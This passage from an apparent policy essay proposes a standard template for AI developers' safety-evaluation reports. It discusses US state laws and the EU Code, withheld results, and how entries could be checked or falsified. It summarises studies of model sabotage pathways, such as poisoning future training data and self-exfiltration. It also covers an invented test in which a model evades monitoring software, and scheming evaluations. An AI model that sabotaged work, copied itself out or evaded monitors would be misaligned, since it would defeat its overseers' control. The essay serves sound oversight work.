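SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. On its face, this ban applies only when a developer has made a statement, as Rule 10b-5(b) does. But the attorney general can also penalise a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, so some silence is punishable, as under Section 11(a).

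The rule on redactions, also in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, comes closest to a "Withheld" entry. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If they do, they must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

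This is better than the EU's rule for public summaries because readers learn that something is missing and why. But the Act asks for summaries, which always leave things out. A developer could shorten ten pages on monitoring evasion to one bland sentence and claim that it had summarised the result and redacted nothing. It could not claim this about a line marked "Withheld".

Each violation carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, far below the $1 billion needed to deter the developer in the earlier example of a false entry. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face the penalty. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If developers had to make a separate statement about each domain, the attorney general could argue that five false statements were five violations.

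Readers can look for some breaches by comparing a developer's report with its framework. The state depends mainly on insiders to learn about hidden results. The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. These employees could more easily show that "Not tested" was false than that a summary was too short.

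### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has almost the same wording as SB 53 on transparency reports, false statements and redactions. A large developer must describe "in detail" in its framework how it "handles" each subject, which is slightly more demanding than describing how it approaches them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment reduced these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

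New York may still be the American state most likely to adopt something like a domain template. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office before they operate a frontier model in the state. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), the office prescribes the form for this statement and can require information in it. Developers that don't file, or don't correct false information, face penalties of $1,000 a day.

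However, the fields named in the Act cover only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. If the office added a line for each risk domain, developers would probably object that legislators intended a business registration. The office would have a stronger legal case if it used its rulemaking power to specify the format of developers' transparency reports, but it's unclear how far that power extends.

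Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes rules on transparency reports, redactions and penalties much like New York's. As its main new reporting requirement, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

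A machine-readable format would help people compare 50 reports, but only if they all used the same fields. Without an agreed list, software couldn't distinguish a developer that left out loss of control from one that, like OpenAI, reports on it under other headings. Illinois could easily fix this by publishing a list of field names and requiring a value for each.

Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028. Auditors can see unredacted material, but the state receives a redacted copy of their report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a safety framework also begins in 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. In 2027, Illinois will therefore ask developers for summaries of assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require. This gap probably won't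 matter much, because large developers already need a framework in California.

The table compares the regimes on the omission of a whole domain.

| Regime | Is an unmentioned domain a breach? | Who could notice? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Yes under the Code, for the four specified risks | AI Office staff | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
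| California, SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework covers it | Readers of both documents, and employees | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only if the framework covers it | Readers of both documents, and the new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Only if the framework covers it | Readers and employees, and auditors from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

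Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers will sell the same models everywhere. That could make a template easier to introduce, because a developer that filled in a list of domains for one state would have little reason to withhold it from the others. The laws also share a weakness, in that a customer misled by a missing domain can't use any of them to seek penalties. New York's and Illinois's laws state that they give private parties no right to sue, and California's leaves its penalties to the attorney general.

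### An early complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required those safeguards.

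OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and its tests hadn't shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project could make its case by comparing the framework with the system card, because both were public. The complaint concerned a missing safeguard, but the same method would reveal a missing test if the framework had clearly promised one. It would not reveal a bad result in a domain that the framework never mentioned. The ambiguity also shows how much a developer gains from writing its own rules, since OpenAI could answer an accusation of breaking the law by explaining what it had meant.

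From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised information about what employees have disclosed under SB 53. If employees report tests that never appeared in a system card, the attorney general's report will be the first official sign of how often developers leave out results that outsiders couldn't have known about.

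## How should a template define domains, answers and withheld results?

California, New York and Illinois mostly let each developer's safety framework determine which risks its reports must cover. A template should instead specify the domains itself, so that whoever fills in the form can't choose them. It should also offer six answers instead of three, because evaluators sometimes test only part of a domain or get inconclusive results. Withheld results are the hardest part of the design, because marking a result "withheld" can itself reveal that a model is dangerous.

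### Who should write the list of domains?

The list of domains could come from a regulator, a standards body, the developer's own framework or the evaluator's contract. The table compares three existing lists. The first is from the EU's Code of Practice, which has the backing of a regulator. The second is from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company proposed to governments in June and which would require large developers to test for four risks and publish a summary of the results. The third is from the version of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that took effect in July.

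| Risk | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's proposed law | Anthropic's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Automated AI research | Only as a cause of loss of control | Yes | Yes |

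Anthropic's two lists appeared about a month apart and differ on cyberattack. A reasonable explanation is that the policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while the proposed law would use a definition of catastrophe like California's. Anthropic also reports cyberattack results in its system cards, but someone who read only its August 2026 risk report, which follows the policy, would not find cyberattack among the main threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called this omission odd. He understood the argument that cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought in practice the company needed to deal with it.

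A developer that chooses which risk domains to report on also decides how to define them. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. The new wording may be better, but anyone comparing two reports needs to know that the definition changed between them.

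The evaluator's contract is probably the worst source for the list of domains, because a developer could negotiate the removal of a domain before testing began. A standards body would have more technical knowledge than a legislature and could revise the list faster, but it couldn't require anyone to use it. A sensible compromise would be for a standards body to draft the list and a regulator to adopt it as a minimum, so that developers and evaluators could add domains but not remove them.

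The EU already does something similar. Besides the four named risks, signatories must look for others within broad types. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, explains that these types include risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Anthropic's policy usefully requires each risk report to give the criteria the company used to choose its threats. Whoever maintains a public list should also publish the criteria used to compile it.

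### How finely should the list divide risks?

A template with a single line for loss of control could hide important differences within that domain. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report on one part of it, the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that led to a later catastrophe. The company divided this risk into eight pathways, such as the model poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company's computers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each pathway separately. METR agreed that five of them added little catastrophic risk, but only "mostly" agreed about the other three, where it found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. A single grade for the whole domain wouldn't have shown readers where those weaknesses were.

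A template that split each of eight domains into eight pathways would have 64 lines, and evaluators would tire and fill in many of them badly. A workable rule is to split a domain only if a reassuring result in one part would tell readers little about the other. Under this rule, chemical and biological weapons should have separate lines, because a model that is poor at chemistry may still be good at virology. Loss of control could stay on one line with two named parts, the ability to evade oversight and the tendency to try.

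A detailed list can also look more complete than it is. METR agreed that low risk on all eight pathways would indicate low sabotage risk overall. Anthropic used the same eight in its August report, but Mowshowitz disagreed that they were enough. He argued that a developer's account of how it dealt with eight listed dangers is good evidence about unexpected dangers only if the developer hadn't prepared for those eight in particular. His objection is reasonable and applies to any published list, because developers will prepare for the items they know about. Good results throughout a template are therefore much weaker evidence about the model as a whole than about the listed domains.

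The template needs a process for adding new risks. Each year, the maintainer could review what evaluators wrote under "other risks" and add a domain when, for example, two independent evaluators have tested for the same unlisted risk. Anthropic also expects the covered risks to change, and proposes that a government agency review at least annually which developers the law covers. The maintainer could update the list of risks on the same schedule. When a domain is added, a database of older reports should mark it "not on the list at the time", because "not tested" would wrongly suggest that evaluators had been asked about it.

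### What may a specialist leave to others?

A specialist shouldn't have to run tests it doesn't understand. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of a specialist stating what it left out. METR assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It said that it hadn't reviewed the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and that it lacked relevant expertise in fields such as cybersecurity. On a template, METR could enter its findings under automated AI research and use a single "Not tested" entry for the remaining domains, naming each one and giving lack of expertise as the reason.

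Every specialist might leave manipulation to someone else. Only the developer knows everyone it has hired, so its model report should list every domain and name whoever tested it, including the developer's own staff. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for outside reviews of its risk reports. The company may divide a report among reviewers by expertise, but every section must go to at least one reviewer.

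### Six answers instead of three

A template that offers only "Result", "Not tested" and "Withheld" has no accurate answer for an evaluator who tested half of a domain. If she picks "Result", readers will think she covered the whole domain, and if she picks "Not tested", they will miss what she found. The table gives a fuller set of answers.

| Answer | When to use it | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
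| Result | The tests support a conclusion about the whole domain | The model version, the method, the score with its uncertainty, and what the result can't rule out |
| Partly tested | The evaluator tested some of the domain's named parts but not all | Results for the tested parts, and a reason for each untested part |
| Inconclusive | A test ran, but its outcome fits both a reassuring and an alarming conclusion | What happened, the range of possible readings, and what would settle the question |
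| Not tested | No test ran | A reason: access, time or money, expertise, no accepted method, or low priority |
| Withheld | A result exists that this reader may not see | A reason, the name of whoever holds the result, and a date for reconsidering |
| Not applicable | The model can't cause this harm | The fact about the model that makes the harm impossible |

Every test is partial, so evaluators could answer "Partly tested" for every domain. The template can prevent this by listing the parts of each domain and reserving that answer for cases where one of them was not tested. Smaller gaps belong in the details of a result. For example, Anthropic scanned the environments in which it trained Opus 4.6 for incentives to seek power, and the scan failed on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of the unscanned environments and found nothing more worrying there. METR learned about the failed scans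 only through private correspondence, but the report could have disclosed them in one sentence.

The boundary between "Result" and "Inconclusive" matters more. To help rule out the automation of AI research, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Five employees initially gave some other answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

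METR objected that these answers were compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. On a template, the survey alone should be marked "Inconclusive". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. With that evidence, "Result" would be a fair answer for the domain. Evaluators will find it easier to choose between "Inconclusive" and "Result" if they write down before a test which outcomes would worry them.

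Developers should mark a domain "Not applicable" only because of a fact about the model. If they skipped testing because they judged the risk to be small, the right label is "Not tested". Larkfield may be right that a model is too weak to escape anyone's control, but readers should be able to see that nobody checked. Even a fact about the model can mislead if it ignores how customers might use the model. A text-only model can't produce a fake phone call by itself, but it could if a customer connected it to a voice generator. Under the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), developers should take into account the software that others may foreseeably build a model into, and they should do the same before marking a domain "Not applicable".

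The template should offer a short fixed list of reasons for "Not tested", with space for an explanation. A regulator could then count how many domains went untested because developers refused access and how many because nobody knew how to test them, since different people would have to fix those two problems.

Some domains will need more than one answer. If Larkfield runs two cyberattack tests and withholds one, it should make an entry for each. Otherwise it could enter "Result" for the test it published and never mention the other.

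### What the word "withheld" gives away

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models for biological weapons risk and finds that 20 are dangerous. If it withheld only those 20 results, readers could tell which models were dangerous. An attacker could use this to choose a model, while other people would lack the evidence to check the finding.

Companies' current guidance could easily produce this pattern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among its member companies, recommends three levels of disclosure for biological tests. The table gives examples from each level. The level for items with an asterisk may depend on the test's results.

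| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested\*, main findings\*, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed results\* |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model | Specific weaknesses\*, training data, private datasets |

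The Forum advises evaluators to name the models they tested, unless a result shows that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. This is sensible for a single report, but if evaluators follow it consistently, readers can infer that a named model has no such weakness and become suspicious whenever a name is missing. ISED recommends analysing what people could infer from shared information about attacks on models. That analysis should also cover what they could infer when an evaluator stops sharing something.

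An evaluator can avoid the problem by withholding a whole class of details regardless of the result. Larkfield could announce that it never publishes the tasks, transcripts or step-by-step scores from its biology tests. All 100 reports would then withhold those details, and readers who saw the entry would still put the chance of danger at 20%. Larkfield must adopt the rule before it sees any results and keep to it when the results are good, which will be hard because the developer of a safe model will want Larkfield to publish the evidence.

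A change of practice can also reveal a result. Larkfield published its biology result for the first model it tested. If it withheld the result for the next model without warning, readers would reasonably suspect that the result was worse.

If the rule covers conclusions as well as details, the public loses 80 reassuring findings so that evaluators can hide 20 alarming ones. Evaluators should therefore usually publish the level of risk and withhold the details, whether the finding is reassuring or alarming. Attackers can learn something from an alarming risk level, but customers and regulators need to know it. OpenAI published its "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, and no one can learn how to break into a network from the rating alone. The main exception is a finding that is itself hazardous, such as the Forum's example of one that confirms a specific new biological threat. For tests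 of that kind, a rule covering the whole result makes sense.

Evaluators can also produce different copies of a template for different readers. On the biology line, the public copy might read "Withheld", a government agency's copy might give the result, and the developer's copy might give both the result and the weakness to fix. ISED distinguishes roughly the same three audiences. The Forum says evaluators may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This is why each "Withheld" entry should be dated.

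### The Vaughn index and the Glomar response

American courts have dealt with similar problems under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. An agency can withhold a record that falls under one of the Act's exemptions, such as the one for national security. Anyone who challenges this is at a disadvantage because they haven't seen the record.

In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington required agencies to itemise what they withheld. LLRX's *Inside the Process of Preparing a Vaughn Index* (2003) explains that the agency must match each withholding with a specific exemption and justify it. According to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*, this list is meant to help a court reach a rational decision without viewing the documents, and to create some balance between the two sides. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Vaughn index*,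 suggests recording each document's date, author and subject, the number of pages reviewed, released and denied, and the exemption claimed.

A Vaughn index for a biology test by Larkfield might look like this. Northgate is an invented government laboratory.

| Item | Pages | Pages published | Reason for withholding the rest | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of methods | 12 | 9 | Developer's confidential information | Larkfield and the developer |
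| Test tasks | 40 | 0 | Public safety | Larkfield and Northgate |
| Transcripts and scores | 310 | 0 | Public safety | Larkfield, Northgate and the developer |

From this, a reader can see that the three missing pages on methods have nothing to do with weapons, and can ask whether all three contain the developer's secrets. Page counts can leak information, though. If the results section usually ran to two pages and this one ran to 60, somebody would guess why. For hazardous tests, it is safer to list only material whose length doesn't depend on the result.

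The main alternative to a Vaughn index is for the agency to show the documents privately to a judge. LLRX points out that requesters then can't challenge the redactions, because they don't know the agency's reasons. The public has a similar problem with the EU's Code, under which officials read the full report but the public summary needn't mark what the developer removed. A Vaughn index also tends to come late, since requesters aren't entitled to one until they sue. Few readers of a model report will sue, so a template should require the index when the report is published.

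AI evaluators have occasionally published something close to an index of what they withheld. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed in an online comment what METR had redacted from its report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list is short and gives no separate reason for each item, but readers learn much more from it than from a note that METR had removed some material.

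The Glomar response reveals much less. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. The following year, the same appeals court required the agency to explain its position publicly in as much detail as it could. An agency has to give this response whether or not it has records, because giving it only when it had them would confirm that they existed.

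A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that a test took place, would prevent readers from telling "Not tested" apart from "Withheld". It would be hard to justify for a whole domain such as biological weapons, because evaluators are already known to test for them and admitting it tells an attacker almost nothing. It might be justified for one classified scenario within a domain. Larkfield could enter "Withheld" under biological weapons and add that it neither confirms nor denies testing any particular pathogen. It should give the same reply about every pathogen, and the template should not offer the Glomar response as a seventh answer.

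### How METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions

Readers can't judge whether a redaction is reasonable without seeing the hidden text, so somebody else has to do it for them. Under Anthropic's policy, the company discloses each redaction in a risk report and aims to give a brief reason, much as California's SB 53 requires. When it commissions an outside review, the reviewer assesses four things:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions;
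- whether the stated reasons are right;
- whether the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether the hidden material bears on any substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

METR applied these criteria to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report after reading the full text. The public version had five redactions, each marked by a footnote. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR thought it should have mentioned operational security too. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could publish some information from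 one passage with little downside.

METR (2025) had also found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance. These reviews are useful because METR checked the reasons one by one and corrected a label. If it had only stated that the redactions were appropriate, readers would have had to take much more on trust.

But most of the undisclosed information that changed METR's assessment probably came from Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions, rather than from redacted passages. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was likely to be worse at this than reported. Other private answers led METR to downgrade one objection from significant to minor and to drop another. METR wrote that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.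 It did not review whether Anthropic should have put the private answers in the report.

The gap was wider in the section on automated research. METR found no redactions there to comment on, but the section relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the employee survey. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer has withheld. On a template, "Withheld" should cover any undisclosed result that supports a conclusion, even if the result was never in a draft.

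A developer can also withhold more than it needs to. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic redacted one incident completely. It had asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to review the draft, with access to internal messages and documents. Claude wrote that the incident was among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended, and that Anthropic could have published an account without the sensitive details. Anthropic published this criticism and called Claude's criticisms fair.

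Claude has a conflict of interest when it reviews a safety report from Anthropic, its maker, though here it criticised the company. An independent reviewer could settle whether a shorter account was possible. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so.

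Someone outside the developer should hold the full result for each "Withheld" entry. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained why it redacted text and named an internal team that could read it. This is better than naming nobody, but it gives a worried customer little independent assurance, because the team works for the developer.

### A report with eight domains

Suppose Larkfield returns a year later to test a larger model from the same developer, with 20 days and a list of eight domains. In a free-form report, Larkfield might write that the model solved 22 of 50 hacking exercises but none of the ten hardest, and that it scored below human experts on questions about chemical and nuclear weapons. These statements would be true, but they would cover only three of the eight domains, and many readers would conclude that the model was less capable than experts in every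 dangerous domain.

On the template, Larkfield would have to make these entries:

| Domain | Answer | Accompanying information |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Result | The model solved 22 of 50 exercises (95% interval: 31% to 58%) and none of the ten hardest. Larkfield tested the release version with safeguards off. The exercises covered websites and office networks, so they can't rule out skill against industrial systems. |
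| Chemical weapons | Result | The model answered 38 of 80 written questions correctly (37% to 58%), and chemists averaged 52. Same version. The questions tested knowledge and can't rule out useful help in a laboratory. |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Result | The model answered 9 of 40 written questions correctly (12% to 38%), and physicists averaged 29. Same version and same limitation. |
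| Loss of control | Partly tested | Ability: when told to hide a forbidden task from monitoring software, the model succeeded in 7 of 100 attempts (3% to 14%). Tendency: not tested, because the developer did not supply the records of ordinary use that the test required. |
| Harmful manipulation | Inconclusive | In an experiment with 120 volunteers, the model's arguments shifted opinions by 3 points more than a neutral text did, on a 100-point scale (−4 to 10). Larkfield had set 5 points as its level of concern. With 1,200 volunteers, the margin of error would be about 2 points. |
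| Automated AI research | Not tested | Reason: access. The test needs five-day runs on the developer's own computers. Larkfield asked for this on 2 March, and the developer refused on 9 March. |
| Biological weapons | Withheld | Reason: public safety. The test concerns a little-known method. Under a rule published before testing began, Larkfield withholds every result from this test, good or bad. Northgate holds the full result. Larkfield will reconsider in 12 months. |
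| Fake audio and video | Not applicable | The model produces only text, and the developer offers it only in a product that can't connect to other software. |

All eight domains now have an entry, though only three have a full public result. Larkfield did the same testing in both versions. It tested six domains in some way, and the free-form report left out three of them.

One of the missing findings, a 7% success rate at evading monitoring, was the most worrying that Larkfield could publish. At that rate, a model that made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.93^50), although monitoring might catch some of the failed attempts and give the developer a chance to step in. Customers would want to know this before giving the model access to their systems.

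In the biology entry, stating whether redactions affect the conclusions, as SecureBio does under AEF-1, would give away the result. If Larkfield wrote that the model seemed safe overall and that the biology result didn't change this, readers would learn that the result was good. If it declined to say so for the next model, they would learn that the result was bad. Larkfield should therefore exclude biological weapons from its overall conclusion every time, and leave it to Northgate to warn the government if the result is alarming.

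The other entries are useful to different people. A customer worried about manipulation could pay for the larger experiment. A regulator interested in automated research could ask the developer why it refused the five-day runs, and would have the date of the refusal.

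## How can the entries be checked, and how can they be evaded?

Larkfield's second form has an entry for all eight domains, but readers have to trust Larkfield on every one. Checking an entry requires comparing it with a separate record, such as a contract or a server log. Such records exist for most entries, but few are public, so an auditor or a regulator would have to do most of the checking. Even a perfect check would miss some evasions, because a developer can run a weak test, or sign a contract that leaves out a domain, and then fill in the form truthfully.

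### Which records could contradict an entry?

| Entry | Record that could contradict it | Who holds it | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Agreed scope of work | Evaluator and developer | Rarely |
| Not tested | Log of the evaluator's use of the model | Developer | No |
| Not tested | Plan registered before testing | Registry | Yes, if the registry is public |
| Not tested | Invoices and usage credits | Evaluator and developer | No |
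| Not tested | Another evaluator's report on the same model | That evaluator | Yes, if published |
| Withheld | Attestation from an independent party | That party | Usually |
| Withheld | Unredacted copy of the report | Regulator | No |
| Not applicable | Developer's threat models | Developer, sometimes a regulator | Rarely |
| Not applicable | Product documentation | Developer | Yes |
| Result | The model's raw outputs | Evaluator or developer | No |

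"Partly tested" and "Inconclusive" don't need separate records, since a checker can compare them with the plan and the raw outputs.

A checker can start by comparing a "Not tested" entry with the agreed scope of work. If Larkfield's contract included a loss-of-control test and its form is marked "Not tested" on that line, someone should explain the change. But a scope of work shows only what the two sides intended, and outsiders seldom see it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, and one of them makes the terms of the agreement confidential.

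Logs are better evidence because they record what the evaluator did. Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails of who connected to a developer's servers and what they did there, mainly to prevent leaks. The same trail could show that Larkfield sent the model 4,000 requests in a week when it claims to have run no test.

The trail of test requests might not show what they were about. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. OpenAI similarly agrees to retain no data from some outside tests. This restriction is sensible because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them. The evaluator therefore has to keep the content, while the developer keeps only the times and volumes of requests. To show that it hasn't edited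 its copy afterwards, the evaluator could give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

Payment records can also help check entries. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as credits for using its models, and spent credits would contradict a claim that Larkfield never used the model. Payment records would be much weaker evidence about a particular domain, because an invoice for eight days of evaluation may not name any domain. There may also be no payment record, because some assessors decline compensation.

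If evaluators registered their plans in advance, anyone could compare a report with its plan, as COMPare did with clinical trials and their protocols. This would work only if evaluators had to register every test they started, since they could otherwise leave out the ones they were nervous about.

Outsiders can check entries most easily against what other evaluators publish. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists what Apollo assessed for each model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, it assessed strategic deception, sabotage, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. If OpenAI had written in a template for that model that no outsider had tested for loss of control, any reader could have used this list to catch the mistake. Survey answers can also help by showing readers whose reports to look for. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI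 named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as organisations it had worked with.

These publications can contradict a developer's form, which should cover everyone the developer hired, but not Larkfield's, because Larkfield may well have run no test in a domain that Apollo tested thoroughly.

### Checking "Withheld" and "Not applicable"

A developer that never tested for biological weapons might falsely enter "Withheld" instead of "Not tested" because it sounds more diligent. An attestation from an independent person who had read the result would rule this out, but the developer's own assurance would not. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This probably helped METR interpret its tests, but METR had to trust OpenAI about what the internal results were.

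In Europe, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, which the public can't see, so its staff could check every "Withheld" entry on a public form. The office could then confirm for each domain whether it holds a result, which would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. The Commission would have to decide to offer this confirmation, because the Code binds developers and not the office.

A "Not applicable" entry is easier to check from outside. Larkfield's entry for fake audio and video relies partly on the claim that the product can't connect to other software. A reader could disprove that in a few minutes by finding a page where the developer sells a version that does connect. The developer's threat models are a better test, because they record which dangers its staff considered realistic. Under the Code, developers must describe their risk scenarios to the AI Office and explain their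 assumptions about how others will build the model into larger systems. If a customer attaches a voice generator in one of those scenarios, the "Not applicable" entry is wrong.

### What five random samples can catch

Checking a result requires looking at what the model produced. The AI Office can start with the five random samples that developers must supply from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a developer reports that its model never evaded monitoring in 100 attempts, but it did so seven times. Five attempts chosen at random have a 31% chance of including at least one of those seven. The office would need 34 randomly chosen attempts to have a 95% chance.

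Five samples are much more likely to reveal common faults. If the model refused in 40% of attempts, making it look less capable than it is, five samples would include at least one refusal about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6^5).

The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and developers must also supply any individual run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, which would surely include a successful evasion. The main weakness is that the developer draws the samples, so a dishonest one could choose convenient runs and call them random. The office could prevent this by asking how many runs there were and then choosing which ones to sample.

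### What an auditor could verify

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine whole AI companies as well as individual models. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to trust the company. The paper doesn't discuss domain templates, so the third column below is an inference from what the researchers expect auditors to detect at each level. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

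| Level | What auditors get | What they could probably check on a template | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, use of several model versions, written statements from the company | Some results, by running their own tests | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, samples of testing logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, and a careless false "Not tested" | $1 million or more |
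| AAL-3 | Several years, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Most deliberate concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections | Selective disclosure by a company determined to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The step between these levels matters most for a template. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements and can't detect intentional concealment, so they would have to take "Not tested" on trust. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, which would probably expose a developer that reported only its best scores. The auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively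 deceiving them.

The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, rely partly on compute accounting (tracking what a company used its computing power for), which is poorly suited to finding a hidden evaluation. At AAL-3, auditors look for undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and a test with 100 attempts to evade a monitor uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to notice small hidden jobs only at AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. An AAL-3 auditor would be more likely to learn of the test by reading messages or talking to staff.

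Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas Brundage's describe how confident anyone should be in the evaluator's conclusions.

- At AL1, the evaluator can query the model and hears the developer's assertions about its internal tests, including any conflicting results.
- At AL2, the evaluator can also retrain the model on its own data, and gets a detailed description of the developer's test methods.
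- At AL3, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and gets the full internal reports and transcripts.

With AL1 access, Larkfield could ask whether any internal test had contradicted its 7% figure for evading monitoring, but it couldn't check the answer. With AL3 access, it could read the internal report. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, and regard AL3 as experimental. Even at AL3, Larkfield couldn't be sure that the developer had handed over every file. To confirm an entry of "Not tested", a checker therefore needs the authority to look for a test as well as permission to read what the developer supplies.

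### A false "Not tested"

There is no well-known case of an AI developer or evaluator writing "Not tested" to hide a bad result. This is weak evidence of honesty, because few reports contain such entries and hardly anyone can check them.

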